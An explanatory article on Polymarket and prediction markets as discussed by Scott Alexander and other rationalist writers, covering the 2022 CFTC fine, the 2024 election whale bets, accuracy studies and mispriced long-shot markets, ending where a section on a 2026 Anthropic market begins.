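# Polymarket as discussed by rationalist and forecasting writers, including Scott Alexander's Mantic Monday

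## Scott Alexander's column and the 2022 fine against Polymarket

Polymarket is a website where people bet money on future events, such as who will win an election or whether a war will end by a given date. It opened in New York in 2020 and took bets only in cryptocurrency for its first five years. It is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A small group of writers had been asking for such markets long before Polymarket existed. Many of them belong to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in sound reasoning who meet on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong. One of the most widely read is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. His column on forecasting has followed Polymarket since February 2021.

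### How the markets work, and four sites

*Prediction Markets Redux* (2026), a post on the long-running computer science blog Computational Complexity, explains that a share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and that its price corresponds to a predicted probability. If a Yes share costs 22 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to get back 40 cents on average, an 18-cent profit, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% buys No shares at 78 cents, expecting 90 cents back, and pushes the Yes price down. The price settles when nobody with money to spare thinks it is wrong enough to be worth trading on, so 22 cents implies roughly a 22% chance. The match is only rough because, as the law firm Katten and the economic consultancy NERA point out in *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), prices reflect traders' preferences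 as well as their beliefs, and so fall short of an objective likelihood.

Polymarket's main rival is Kalshi, a US company that got the government's permission before it opened. Both use real money. Metaculus, the site Alexander wrote about first, has no shares. Its users state probabilities and earn points for accuracy, so it is reputation-based forecasting and not strictly a market, though Alexander has often called it one. Manifold, which opened in early 2022, uses play money called mana and lets any user write a question.

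The case for such markets predates all four sites. The economist Robin Hanson had argued since around 1990 that betting makes people pay for being confidently wrong, so the odds could guide disputed questions of science and policy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over two decades and found most of them poor; in later tournaments he identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who stayed accurate from year to year. Alexander, in an early column at Astral Codex Ten, traced the current interest in forecasting to exasperation with Iraq War pundits who declared that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and kept their standing when he turned out not to. Market prices give readers something to compare such claims with. If a pundit is repeatedly certain about events priced at 50%, readers can eventually count who was right.

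### From Metaculus Monday to Mantic Monday

Alexander began the column at the start of February 2021 with *Metaculus Monday*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to raise awareness of prediction markets and knew of three, none of which satisfied him. PredictIt had a special arrangement with the government that kept bets small. Augur, a decentralized market on the Ethereum blockchain, barely functioned. Metaculus avoided gambling law by using "fake Internet points". He called this a disappointing solution, but he admired the team and named the column after their site.

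A pair of Metaculus forecasts impressed Alexander most in that first column. In September 2020 Metaculus had asked its users how many Americans would die of COVID in 2021 if the US allowed human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and how many would die if it did not. The answers were 295,000 and 343,000. Alexander took the difference as an estimate of how many more people would die if the US refused the trials, about 50,000. The trials may not explain the whole difference, since a world in which the government allows them may differ in other ways too, a problem he discussed years later.

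A week later, readers told Alexander about markets he had missed, including Polymarket. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) introduced it as a site with about two dozen contracts, some above $5 million. Alexander expected good predictions with that much money at stake, but he found a 6% chance that Donald Trump, who had left office in January, would be president again by 31 March. He tried to bet against it, but the site's payment app never sent him a security code, and the cryptocurrency he then bought elsewhere was stuck in a backed-up transfer system for two days.

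Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten worked out why other traders hadn't corrected the price. A No share at 94 cents seemed to offer an easy 6% in under two months, which Alexander pointed out was about 40% a year. But one reader put the cost of getting in and out at 2% each way, leaving a profit of about 2%. Another said that anyone comfortable with cryptocurrency could make 4.2% over the same weeks by buying Bitcoin and selling futures on it. The annual figure was also misleading, because a bet this safe might not be available six times a year. And Polymarket, unlike PredictIt, had no letter of tolerance from the regulators, so traders had to allow for the authorities closing it at any moment. These reasons explain the 6% fairly well. They also mean that a low price on a new, awkward market could be almost entirely due to the drawbacks of trading there, and that a reader who took it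 as a true probability would have been badly wrong about Trump.

According to the *Mantic Mondays* entry in an index of the blog's archive, the column had become Mantic Monday by 21 March 2021 ("mantic" means relating to divination). Polymarket was by then a regular source, and an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 7/26*, published in July 2021, shows what Alexander wanted from it. He described hearing about a monkeypox case in the US. Polymarket put the chance of it spreading at 22%, and he found that number faster and more useful than an article that dithered for several paragraphs and concluded that officials were warning people not to panic. He wrote that it would be "a minor victory" if news reports one day routinely quoted Polymarket's estimate of the chance that at least one other person would catch the disease.

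In the same column, Alexander reviewed the terms of Kalshi, which had just opened to the public. Traders could put up to $25,000 into a market, about thirty times PredictIt's limit of $850. He was more concerned about the fees, which he first estimated at around 10%. He then added a correction from the company, which said they would average about 3.5% for someone who made offers as often as they took them. Tetlock had found that rounding a superforecaster's estimate of 63% to 60% or 65% makes it less accurate. A market can't be that precise if the fees for correcting a three-point error are more than three points.

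### The CFTC's order and Alexander's reply

On 3 January 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that regulates futures and other derivatives, settled charges against Polymarket for $1.4 million. According to the CFTC (2022), each Polymarket question consisted of a pair of binary options, contracts that pay a set amount or nothing. Such options are swaps under US law, and only a registered exchange may offer swaps to the public. Polymarket had never registered, though it had run more than 900 markets since about June 2020. The CFTC's reasoning did not consider whether the prices were accurate or useful to the public. The agency ordered Polymarket to wind down every market that broke the rules and to commit no further violations, and it reduced the penalty because the company had cooperated.

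Alexander responded five weeks later in Astral Codex Ten's *The Passage Of Polymarket* (2022). As he understood the settlement, Polymarket had to bar Americans from its real-money markets but could keep operating everywhere else. He lamented this in a sentence containing the phrases "very poor news", "villanous political nonentity" and "vital prediction nexus", whose initials each spell VPN, the software that hides which country a user is in. Many Americans evidently did use VPNs to trade on Polymarket, whether or not they got the idea from him.

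Alexander had little sympathy for Polymarket's claim, made in the opening words of its website, to be decentralized. A decentralized market, as cryptocurrency enthusiasts use the term, is a program that runs on many computers with nobody in charge, so regulators have no one to fine. Polymarket's contracts did run on a blockchain, and automated programs quoted the prices. But traders could reach the contracts only through Polymarket's website, and its staff decided who had won. The company charged no fees and made its money by providing liquidity, which means standing ready to trade so that others can buy and sell without moving the price much. It also had a chief executive, a New York headquarters and millions of dollars from investors, and Alexander remarked that some people might call that a "center". The CFTC likewise said that Polymarket "creates, defines, hosts, and resolves" its contracts.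 Neither Alexander nor Collins Belton, a lawyer he quoted, could tell how much Polymarket would have had to change to be safe from regulators. Belton thought it hard to say whether giving up the website and the trading on its own account would have been enough.

Alexander also passed on a rumour, which he said he "absolutely cannot substantiate", about why the CFTC acted when it did. Kalshi had spent two years winning the CFTC's approval and had a former CFTC commissioner on its board. Its legal status obliged it to move slowly while unlicensed competitors took its customers. According to the rumour, Kalshi therefore had a motive to see Polymarket punished, and friends at the CFTC. The motive is plausible. A June 2022 column at Astral Codex Ten quoted an account of Kalshi's beginnings in which the founders cold-called 60 lawyers and every one advised them to give up, and a company that went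 through that would resent a rival that skipped it. But there is no evidence beyond the motive, and the CFTC already had a reason to object because Polymarket had offered swaps without registering.

Alexander's larger complaint was that the US was damaging its own ability to forecast. He wrote that it was becoming "the North Korea of forecasting". In 2008, 22 prominent economists, including five Nobel laureates, asked the CFTC to legalize prediction markets, and it refused. According to Alexander, Tetlock then showed that fairly basic methods could beat CIA analysts who had access to classified information, and the government declined to use them. He argued that a US ban would hold prediction markets back everywhere and make decisions worse worldwide, because the US has an outsized share of the world's money, users and programmers.

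Parts of this are exaggerated. The tournament that made Tetlock famous was a US intelligence project, and the intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market for some years. The law also doesn't explain everything, since Britain has long allowed betting on elections without its government using the odds to guide policy. Alexander's point about America's share of money and talent is a fair answer on the size of the markets, but a weaker one on whether officials would listen to them.

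Alexander wrote about the CFTC again in May 2024, when it proposed a rule on event contracts, its term for prediction market shares. By law, the agency was to favour contracts on economic events, disfavour those on atrocities or "gaming", and review most others one at a time. The proposal would have counted elections and awards ceremonies as gaming, because people compete in them and others bet on the winner, and would have prohibited contracts on them by default. One motive was the agency's workload, since exchanges had listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and 131 in 2021 alone. The agency also feared having to investigate an election if someone accused a trader of manipulating it.

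Alexander thought this was like banning surgery to spare lawyers malpractice suits. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), he pointed out that election betting had brought none of the predicted harms in Britain, and that defence contractors, fossil fuel companies and banks already had billions at stake in American elections. He thought a few more people with a few thousand dollars on Kalshi would hardly make anyone more likely to rig one. He conceded that most election bettors were "degenerate gamblers" but blamed the restrictions for this. If the law allowed seven-figure bets, he expected firms with a lot to lose from an election to use the markets as insurance and to outweigh the gamblers. He offered no evidence for this prediction, which is the weakest of his points.

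He expected the rule to hurt Kalshi most and to leave Polymarket, which already blocked American users, mostly unaffected. Instead, Kalshi came to dominate the US market, largely through sports. By July 2026 it had about two-thirds of the two platforms' combined trading, according to the Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Polymarket has operated legally in the US since the end of 2025, through a dollar-based platform that it opened under CFTC regulation after buying a licensed exchange called QCEX. Its separate cryptocurrency site is still off limits to Americans. On 1 October 2026, PYMNTS's *CFTC Moves to Define Prediction Markets as Swaps Amid Jurisdiction Battle* (2026) reported that the agency was writing its claim of authority over these markets into federal regulations by classifying them as swaps, as it had when it fined Polymarket.

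### Three conditions for a successful market

Most of *The Passage Of Polymarket* is about what a better market would look like. Alexander thought there ought to be a prediction market worth $1 billion, perhaps $10 billion, and that one would appear when a site combined real money, ease of use, and questions that users could create and subsidize.

When a reader proposed using reputation instead of money, Alexander explained in the Astral Codex Ten comments why he insisted on money. He said that he was a well-known commentator and everyone knew he used Metaculus, yet nobody had ever asked him his score. He also argued that points were easy to game, for instance by opening new accounts and staking the free points on long shots until one came in. And a newcomer who was sure a site was wrong could bet their savings on a real-money market, but only the free starting allowance on a points site.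 A Metaculus employee replied that two organizations with high hiring standards did look at Metaculus track records. Alexander later came to view reputation-based sites more favorably. Other readers objected to the use of money. One didn't want to live in a society that based its decisions on the bets of anonymous gamblers, and was told that betting is a way to sort honest forecasts from self-serving ones.

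Ease of use included a decent interface and search, as well as enough liquidity to trade. A site fell short of this standard if it required knowledge of cryptocurrency or excluded Americans.

The third condition was the one Alexander cared about. Polymarket already had good questions on Trump's election chances, but the year before, he had wanted a market on whether Alameda County, California, would permit indoor gatherings of 50 people on 8 January 2022, his wedding day. He would have paid to subsidize it, which means putting money into the market for someone who knows the answer to win. A layman trying to hire an expert can't tell a good one from a bad one. A subsidy avoids this problem by giving people who know the answer a reason to trade, so the asker doesn't have to identify them.

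Polymarket did take suggestions on the chat service Discord, and many became markets, but they had to be of general interest and the staff had to agree. Alexander compared this to a Twitter on which every post required an email to Jack Dorsey, its founder, and Manifold borrowed the comparison for its launch announcement, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold Markets*. When he asked people in the business why they wouldn't open the door further, they said that most users write bad resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a market pays out on Yes or No. Employees would end up ruling on strangers' love lives and making somebody angry whichever way they went. Manifold's answer was to let whoever wrote the question rule on it, at the traders' own risk. He admired that. (His blog's grants programme had given Manifold early money, a history he went over in Astral Codex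 Ten's *Open Thread 298*.)

A week later two readers, Gustavo Lacerda and Nuño Sempere, drew the three conditions as the three dimensions of a cube, which Alexander printed in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of 14 February 2022 under the heading "Alexander Cube". Each of the existing sites sat at a corner with two conditions out of three:

| Site | Real money | Easy to use | Users create questions |
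|---|---|---|---|
| Augur | yes | no | yes |
| Polymarket | yes | yes | no |
| Manifold | no | yes | yes |

No prediction market had all the qualities Alexander wanted. He hoped that Manifold would find a currency people wanted as much as money, or that Polymarket would become so successful abroad that the US had to let it in. He had the most faith in someone building a market so decentralized that the CFTC either accepted it or couldn't shut it down.

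Events came closest to the second of these hopes, but Polymarket returned to the US without the feature Alexander wanted. He was still asking for it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026, where he also expressed regret about the gambling and reported that Sempere now called the diagram the "Siskind Cube", after Alexander's surname. He now wanted users to resolve the questions, which could be subjective if they liked. The largest change was that the person with the question, who put up a subsidy in the 2022 version, would now receive a percentage of the trading volume for writing, running and promoting it. This is a better deal for someone whose question attracts many traders, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about indoor gatherings in Alameda County, because that market would have hardly any volume.

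Polymarket gave Alexander three reasons for refusing: regulatory problems, fear that badly written questions would hurt its reputation, and always having something more important to do. Manifold would not add real money because Polymarket and Kalshi already dominated that business. Alexander hadn't asked Kalshi but assumed it would blame the regulators. He still called the far corner of the cube "a billion dollar bill waiting to be picked up".

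Alexander's third condition for a prediction market to strike it big was that users could create their own markets. Kalshi has succeeded since 2022 without allowing this, and investors valued it at $22 billion in its latest funding round, according to the Associated Press. The condition may still be necessary for the personal and local questions he had in mind, but for those questions Polymarket's worry about its reputation deserves more weight than he gave it. A Manifold user who rules dishonestly on his own question makes other people lose some mana, the site's play money, but on a real-money site he could bet on the question first and profit from his ruling.

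## The 2024 election and the dispute over money and reputation

On the eve of the 2024 US presidential election, shares in a Donald Trump victory cost about 60 cents on Polymarket. Forecasters on Metaculus, where no money is at stake, put his chance at about 50%. Trump won, and many people took this as proof that the market had been right. Alexander thought the market had overpriced Trump by about ten cents, and that his victory was almost no evidence against this. The argument that followed was about one very rich trader and whether betting money improves forecasts. Alexander had assumed that it does when he called for a real-money market in 2022.

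### Théo's bets

The trader was a Frenchman who called himself Théo. In To Vima's *The Trump Betting Whale Speaks Out*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal interview from just before the vote, he described himself as a former bank trader who was new to political betting. He began by betting several million dollars on Trump in August, when Polymarket's odds were roughly even. He spread his purchases over weeks to avoid raising the price, but other traders noticed and stopped quoting prices while his account was buying. He then opened three more accounts. By the time of the interview, the four accounts held about a quarter of the shares in Trump winning the Electoral College and over 40% of those in his winning the popular vote. Théo could not have sold these shares without crashing the market.

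Those accounts had staked about $30 million, and he had others. After the election, the analytics firm Chainalysis linked as many as 11 accounts to him and put his profit above $85 million, according to Bloomberg's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale's Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024). He eventually staked $80 million, and told the journalist Joe Nocera, in *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*, that he had sold virtually all his liquid assets to raise the money.

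Alexander described the effect on the odds in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, published on Astral Codex Ten soon after the vote. Until early October, Trump's chance was consistently about 4 points higher on Polymarket than on Metaculus. Then Théo began buying in earnest, and the gap widened to as much as 13 points. Prices also rose on Kalshi, PredictIt and the British exchange Betfair. Alexander attributed this to arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If Trump shares cost 62 cents on Polymarket and 54 on Betfair, a trader could buy Trump shares on Betfair and No shares on Polymarket at 38 cents, spending 92 cents to collect $1 whoever won. Each such trade raises the price on Betfair and lowers it on Polymarket. Arbitrage could not affect Metaculus, where the estimate stayed near 50%.

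### What one election can show

In his main argument, Alexander compares Trump's victory to a single coin flip that lands heads, with Metaculus as a fair coin and Polymarket as a biased one that lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that the coin is fair and gives a 10% chance that it is biased. After seeing heads, they can use Bayes' theorem to update, multiplying each prior belief by the probability it gave to heads. The results are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the fair coin and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the biased one, so their new belief that the coin is fair is 0.45/0.51, or 88%. Someone who began undecided would move only to 55% for the biased coin, and even after five heads in a row would still give a 29% chance that the coin was fair.

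If the coin is biased, it would take about 150 flips to raise the odds of bias from even to 20 to 1. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The biased coin averages six heads in ten flips, which raises the odds by a factor of about 1.22. At one flip per presidential election, 150 flips would take 600 years.

This part of the argument is correct, so nearly everything depends on what a person believed beforehand. Alexander had been 90% confident that Metaculus had the better estimate, and gave three reasons.

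One was the forecasters' track record. Alexander cited a comparison of forecasts for the 2022 midterms by a blogger called First Sigma, in which every forecaster that used no money beat every real-money market. But First Sigma had warned on Manifold that the races were highly correlated, so the site that best guessed the country's overall lean would probably score best. Metaculus usually leaned a few points more Democratic than Polymarket, and Democrats did better than expected. By Alexander's own reasoning, the result is little more evidence than one coin flip. He also cited a longer comparison by Maxim Lott, which found the real-money markets and the polling site FiveThirtyEight about equally good, with FiveThirtyEight very slightly ahead. This evidence doesn't seem enough to justify 90%.

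Alexander also thought real-money markets have structural problems. Taxes, fees and the risk of a wrong ruling can make it unprofitable to correct a small error, and regulations keep out many of the best-informed traders. After Harris lost, PredictIt still gave her a 7% chance of being the next president. These costs explain small errors like that one well, especially when a correction would tie up money for months, but they are a much weaker explanation for a 60-cent price on a share that would pay out within days. Anyone who believed the chance was 50% could buy the opposite share for 40 cents and expect a quick 25% return.

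Alexander's last reason was Théo. He estimated that Polymarket would have stood at about 54% without Théo, and he was unwilling to give one man's opinion that much weight against everyone else's. Théo might have pushed the price to 90% if he had been ten times as rich, or to only 56% with half as much money, but Trump's real chance of winning could not depend on Théo's wealth. By Alexander's estimate, though, Théo accounts for six of the ten cents. The other four were Polymarket's usual lean towards Trump, and Alexander has to rely on the midterm record and the structural costs to call those a mistake.

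### Why nobody corrected the price

Advocates of prediction markets usually argue that if a rich man bets on a wrong opinion, thousands of people will bet against him to take his money. Alexander agreed that this usually works and tried to calculate why it had not in Théo's case. An American who wanted to bet against Théo needed a VPN, an account at a cryptocurrency exchange and a digital wallet, and had to move money through the exchange and the wallet. Alexander guessed that anyone who could manage this was probably a tech worker with about $1 million.

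The Kelly criterion is a formula for the bet size that maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. For a share with price *p* that the bettor thinks has probability *q* of paying out, it recommends staking a fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of that wealth. Someone who agreed with Metaculus gave Harris a 50% chance and could buy her shares for 40 cents, so they should stake 0.10/0.60, or one sixth. For a bettor with $1 million, that is about $166,000. Alexander thought this an insane amount for nearly anyone to risk on a single event, and suggested $2,000 as more realistic. At $2,000 each, it would take between 15,000 and 35,000 people to match Théo, and he doubted there were that many who knew about Polymarket, understood the election, could handle the cryptocurrency and hadn't already bet.

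His count is somewhat high. At those prices, every 60 cents bet on Trump needs only 40 cents bet on Harris, so 10,000 to 25,000 people would have been enough. But the incentive was even weaker than he suggested. A $2,000 bet on Harris had an expected profit of $500, but it required an evening of paperwork and had an even chance of losing the full $2,000. The formula also assumes that the bettor is certain of the 50% estimate. Someone who lowers their estimate to 45% because the market price may reflect information they lack should bet half as much.

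A hobby trader who examined the accounts on LessWrong in mid-October gave another explanation. Polymarket's trades are public on the blockchain, so anyone could see that the accounts buying Trump had just deposited another $5.5 million. Skilled traders expected the price to go higher, so they waited to bet against it. Waiting was sensible for each of them, but it left the price where Théo had put it.

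### The neighbour polls and the case for the market

Théo believed that polls missed Trump supporters who were reluctant to admit it. At first he relied on public evidence: a table showing how far Trump had outperformed his swing-state polls in 2020, and a few September polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. Harris did several points worse on that question, he explained in *How the Trump whale correctly called the election*, a Wall Street Journal article from the day after the vote. On 15 October he approached the polling company YouGov to run such polls for him privately.

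In Michigan, about 1,200 respondents preferred Harris by 49% to 46%, but thought their neighbours preferred Trump by 52% to 37%. The Pennsylvania results were almost the same. In Wisconsin, Trump led by one point when respondents gave their own preference and by 16 points when they gave their neighbours'. According to Nocera, Théo reasoned that if Trump had a 60% chance in each of these three states, Harris, who needed all three, had at best a 10% chance of winning them. He concluded that Trump was 90% likely to win the election.

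Before the election result, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote on LessWrong that Théo was a "rich idiot" who was doing forecasters a favour, because the money he was likely to lose would attract skilled traders. He used the Kelly formula to work out what a bettor must believe from the size of his bet. Someone who stakes half his wealth at 60 cents must think the probability is about 80%, or more than 90% if he has a normal aversion to risk. Gietelink Oldenziel didn't think anyone could know that much about an American election. Other users replied that a trader with secret information would have good reason to let people think he was a fool. When news of the private polls came out, Gietelink Oldenziel added a note to the top of his post that began "I was wrong" and said that Théo had been the informed trader after all.

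He conceded too much, because Théo had bet $30 million before hiring YouGov, and Trump's price had passed 60 cents by 18 October, well before the results arrived at the end of the month. The calculation is also faulty, because Harris's chance of winning all three states falls to 10% or less only if the states are nearly independent, and these three have voted for the same party in every presidential election since 1992. If they always voted together, her chance of winning all three would be the same as her chance of winning one, about 40%. The neighbour question picked the right winner, but the ordinary question in the same polls came much closer to Trump's margin, which was less than two points in each state.

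Alexander was unimpressed by the private polls for a more general reason. Dozens of intelligent people had made plausible arguments before the election, about half for each side, so someone was bound to look prescient afterwards. He added that people must commission private polls often, since private pollsters exist, and that there is no reason to expect these polls to be much better than public ones. His argument is a little hasty, because hardly anyone had paid much attention to the neighbour question, but the margins support him.

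Others thought the result was enough to show that Polymarket had been right. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024), a post on an economics blog, credits the biggest whale with moving the market towards accuracy. Haseeb Qureshi made a more careful case in *What Polymarket got Right that the Experts Got Wrong* (2024). He is managing partner of Dragonfly, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, and does not say in the post whether the firm had a stake in Polymarket. He conceded that it takes over 100 flips to tell a 60% coin from a fair one. But he complained that when the market disagreed with the polls, which every trader could read, journalists never considered that traders might know something the polls had missed. He also stressed that Polymarket was fast. It had Trump at 97% by midnight, before the media had called a single swing state, because traders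 saw him beating his polls in places like New York and Florida and inferred that the same error would appear everywhere. Alexander had also praised Polymarket's performance on election night.

Qureshi relied heavily on the $3.6 billion in trades on the presidential race. But trading volume is a poor guide to how much money was available to bet against Théo. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) also noted in *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* that two blockchain firms had found that much of Polymarket's volume could be wash trading, in which people trade back and forth to inflate the figures. Qureshi also wrote that JP Morgan and large hedge funds were "using" Polymarket, which may mean only that they looked at the prices. Alexander had never heard of a hedge fund betting on a prediction market.

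Alexander's own readers raised the objection that gives him the most trouble. Just before the vote, Astral Codex Ten commenters pointed out that Trump's odds were between 57% and 60% on Polymarket, Kalshi and Betfair, and that hundreds of millions of dollars had changed hands on Betfair. Arbitrage should pull a distorted price down as well as pull the others up, so it was unclear why one man in Paris would outweigh everyone on Betfair who thought nothing had changed. A former professional gambler suggested that bookmakers follow the biggest market rather than build their own election models.

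PredictIt offers a partial test, since its $850 limit prevented any single large bettor from moving its prices. A LessWrong user calculated that between 6 October and mid-October, Trump's lead over Harris grew by 18.6 cents on Polymarket and 9 cents on PredictIt, and inferred that about half of Polymarket's shift had nothing to do with large bettors. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, put Trump's average odds in the final month at 59.5% on Polymarket, one or two points less on Betfair and 53% on PredictIt. The PredictIt figure is very close to the 54% that Alexander thought Polymarket would have shown without Théo, but Crane and Strumpf interpret it differently, arguing that the limit stops well-informed, profit-seeking traders from betting enough to set the price. One election isn't enough evidence to decide between these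 interpretations.

### Whether money improves accuracy

Alexander had once been sceptical of forecasting without money. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), written two weeks after his article on the Polymarket fine, he said that Metaculus and Manifold had softened his view, though he still thought Metaculus rewarded the wrong thing. It gave points for almost any forecast to encourage people to take part. One user stood to gain 58 points if Russia invaded Ukraine and 32 if it didn't. Alexander imagined Susan, who researches one question for an hour and earns 200 points, and Randy, who spends ten seconds on each of 360 questions and earns about 50 points on each. Randy finishes the hour with 90 times her score. Yet many top-ranked Metaculus users were excellent forecasters, and Alexander admitted that the system somehow worked.

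*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), by Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, compared the odds for 208 American football games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, and found them equally accurate. The paper speculated that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money goes mostly to those who have forecast well before, since nobody can bring in a fortune from elsewhere. Théo fits this idea. However, Servan-Schreiber had founded NewsFutures, and the result may not extend to subjects such as interest rates, which fewer people study for pleasure than football.

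In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to a poll, where they stated probabilities and received accuracy scores. Over two years, both groups forecast the answers to 261 questions about world politics. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll's probabilities. But the polls beat the market when the researchers let forecasters work in teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for excessive caution. This result supports Alexander's trust in Metaculus, which also weights its users by their records. It offers little evidence about whether betting real money improves forecasts, because the traders competed for a place in a ranking rather than for cash.

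Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Much of this gap comes from novelty questions, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, which were common on Polymarket. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, Polymarket and Kalshi no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt stayed ahead. Markets with more trading were no more accurate. Their measure treats a 51% price on the wrong outcome the same as a 99% price, so it can't show whether the prices were accurate as probabilities.

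Crane and Strumpf, using trading data that Kalshi supplied, reached a much more favourable verdict with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In the presidential race Polymarket scored 0.166, and the models of FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* each scored 0.252. But a forecaster who gave the eventual winner a 60% chance every day would have scored 0.16, and one who said 50% would have scored 0.25, so the thirty daily scores mostly repeat a single result. The nineteen Senate races are more informative. Polymarket and Kalshi each scored 0.090 in them, and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.094. In House districts, where little money was at stake, FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

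Direct comparisons on matched questions are scarcer, and interested parties made several of them. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket with a panel of superforecasters on 25 central bank meetings. The panel did better, scoring 0.102 to Polymarket's 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the panel's forecasts, but both sides forecast the same decisions on the same days, which makes this better evidence than any election. A Metaculus employee compared 64 matched questions and found that Metaculus did better than Manifold, scoring 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, though far more people had forecast on the Metaculus versions.

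The little evidence available favors Polymarket over Manifold. After the 2024 election, the Manifold user responsible for judging which site had done better leaned towards Polymarket, mostly because it had given Trump higher odds in nearly every swing state. This is the problem First Sigma described, this time in Polymarket's favor. A student writing a thesis on the two sites in 2025 set out to avoid it by pairing at least 150 markets on unrelated subjects. In the early data on Manifold, some of the widest gaps came from questions that Manifold users had forgotten, where the price stayed the same for weeks while Polymarket's changed.

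Hypermind (2026), a company that runs play-money markets, announced in July that its prices were about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi. Across 1,141 markets since 2014, it had an average Brier score of 0.119. Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151 after an adjustment for subject matter. The three sites had listed very few identical questions, so Hypermind did not claim to be more accurate. The comparison still favours Hypermind because it averages the company's own scores over the life of each market, including the last days when the answer is often obvious, but uses the other sites' scores from the halfway point.

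## Markets whose prices or rulings misled readers

Accuracy scores average hundreds of markets, but most readers look up one price and take it at face value. In the spring of 2025, Polymarket's price implied a 3% chance that Jesus Christ would return by the end of the year.

### Why Jesus traded at 3 cents

Traders bet more than $100,000 on this question within three days of its opening. Eric Neyman, writing on LessWrong, first explained why nobody corrected the price. A No share pays $1 only at the end of December, so its buyer is in effect lending money until then. To push the price down to 1%, traders would have had to tie up more than $1 million to win about $13,000.

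If an event has no chance of happening and Treasury bills yield 4% a year, a buyer should pay at most $1 ÷ 1.04^0.75, or 97.1 cents, for a No share with nine months to go. That leaves 2.9 cents of the dollar for Yes, so the price would be near 3% even though the event is impossible.

Someone still has to buy Yes at that price. Neyman considered whether the buyers were pranksters, believers or people hoping for a wrong ruling, and found none of these explanations convincing. He preferred a theory from his friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket. Holders of No shares might want their cash back before December. If they saw a very good bet on the New York mayoral race in the autumn, they might sell No for 95 cents to free the money. Yes would then cost 5 cents, and someone who had bought it at 3 could sell at a large profit without believing that Jesus would return. A commenter added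 that Polymarket pays traders to keep offers open, and that at extreme prices it pays only those who quote on both sides, which gives traders another reason to bid for Yes.

Neyman's best evidence came from Kentucky. In June 2024 the Democrats traded at 6.5% to win the state, and he put their real chance at about 1%. A No share bought at 93.5 cents would therefore be worth about 99 cents on average in November, a return of some 16% a year. Traders passed it up because they wanted cash for other election bets. By late October Kamala Harris's price in Kentucky had fallen to 0.3%, but on election day it jumped to about 1.5% as people sold their No shares to raise money, although her chances had not improved. Anyone who bought at 0.3% and sold that day got back five times their stake. Interest rates alone can't explain a 16% return. Neyman argues that cash already in Polymarket was worth more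 than cash outside it, because moving money in required cryptocurrency and took days.

Traders eventually put $3.3 million on the Jesus market, and those who bet on No earned 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). That return is for No shares bought in April, which implies a price of about 96 cents. The extra return over Treasury bills is a reasonable reward for the risk that hackers rob the site or the voters who settle disputes get it wrong. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Yes was still around 3% by the end of the year. If so, locked-up cash only partly explains the price, because a 3% gain in one month comes to more than 40% a year.

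Polymarket opened the same question for 2026, and in February it added a second market on whether the price in the first would pass 5% by the 17th. Traders who had bet on the second market could profit by buying Yes in the first. As Gizmodo reported, they soon pushed the price to 4.7%.

Polymarket has tried to fix the underlying problem by paying 4% a year on some long-dated political and geopolitical positions since September 2025, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A No buyer who earns interest loses little by waiting and can pay closer to a dollar. The fix seems partial. In March 2026, a Donald Trump win in 2028 still traded at 2% in a market that paid interest, even though the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time. The distortion is worst for prices near 0% or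 100%. At 50%, buyers on both sides give up the same interest, so the lost interest doesn't push the price in either direction.

### The Anthropic market

The Jesus market at least attracted millions of dollars. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop its objections to its products being used for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. Many people thought the Pentagon was trying to punish the company, or even destroy it. In his Astral Codex Ten column three days later, Alexander checked the markets to see how badly the company had been hurt.

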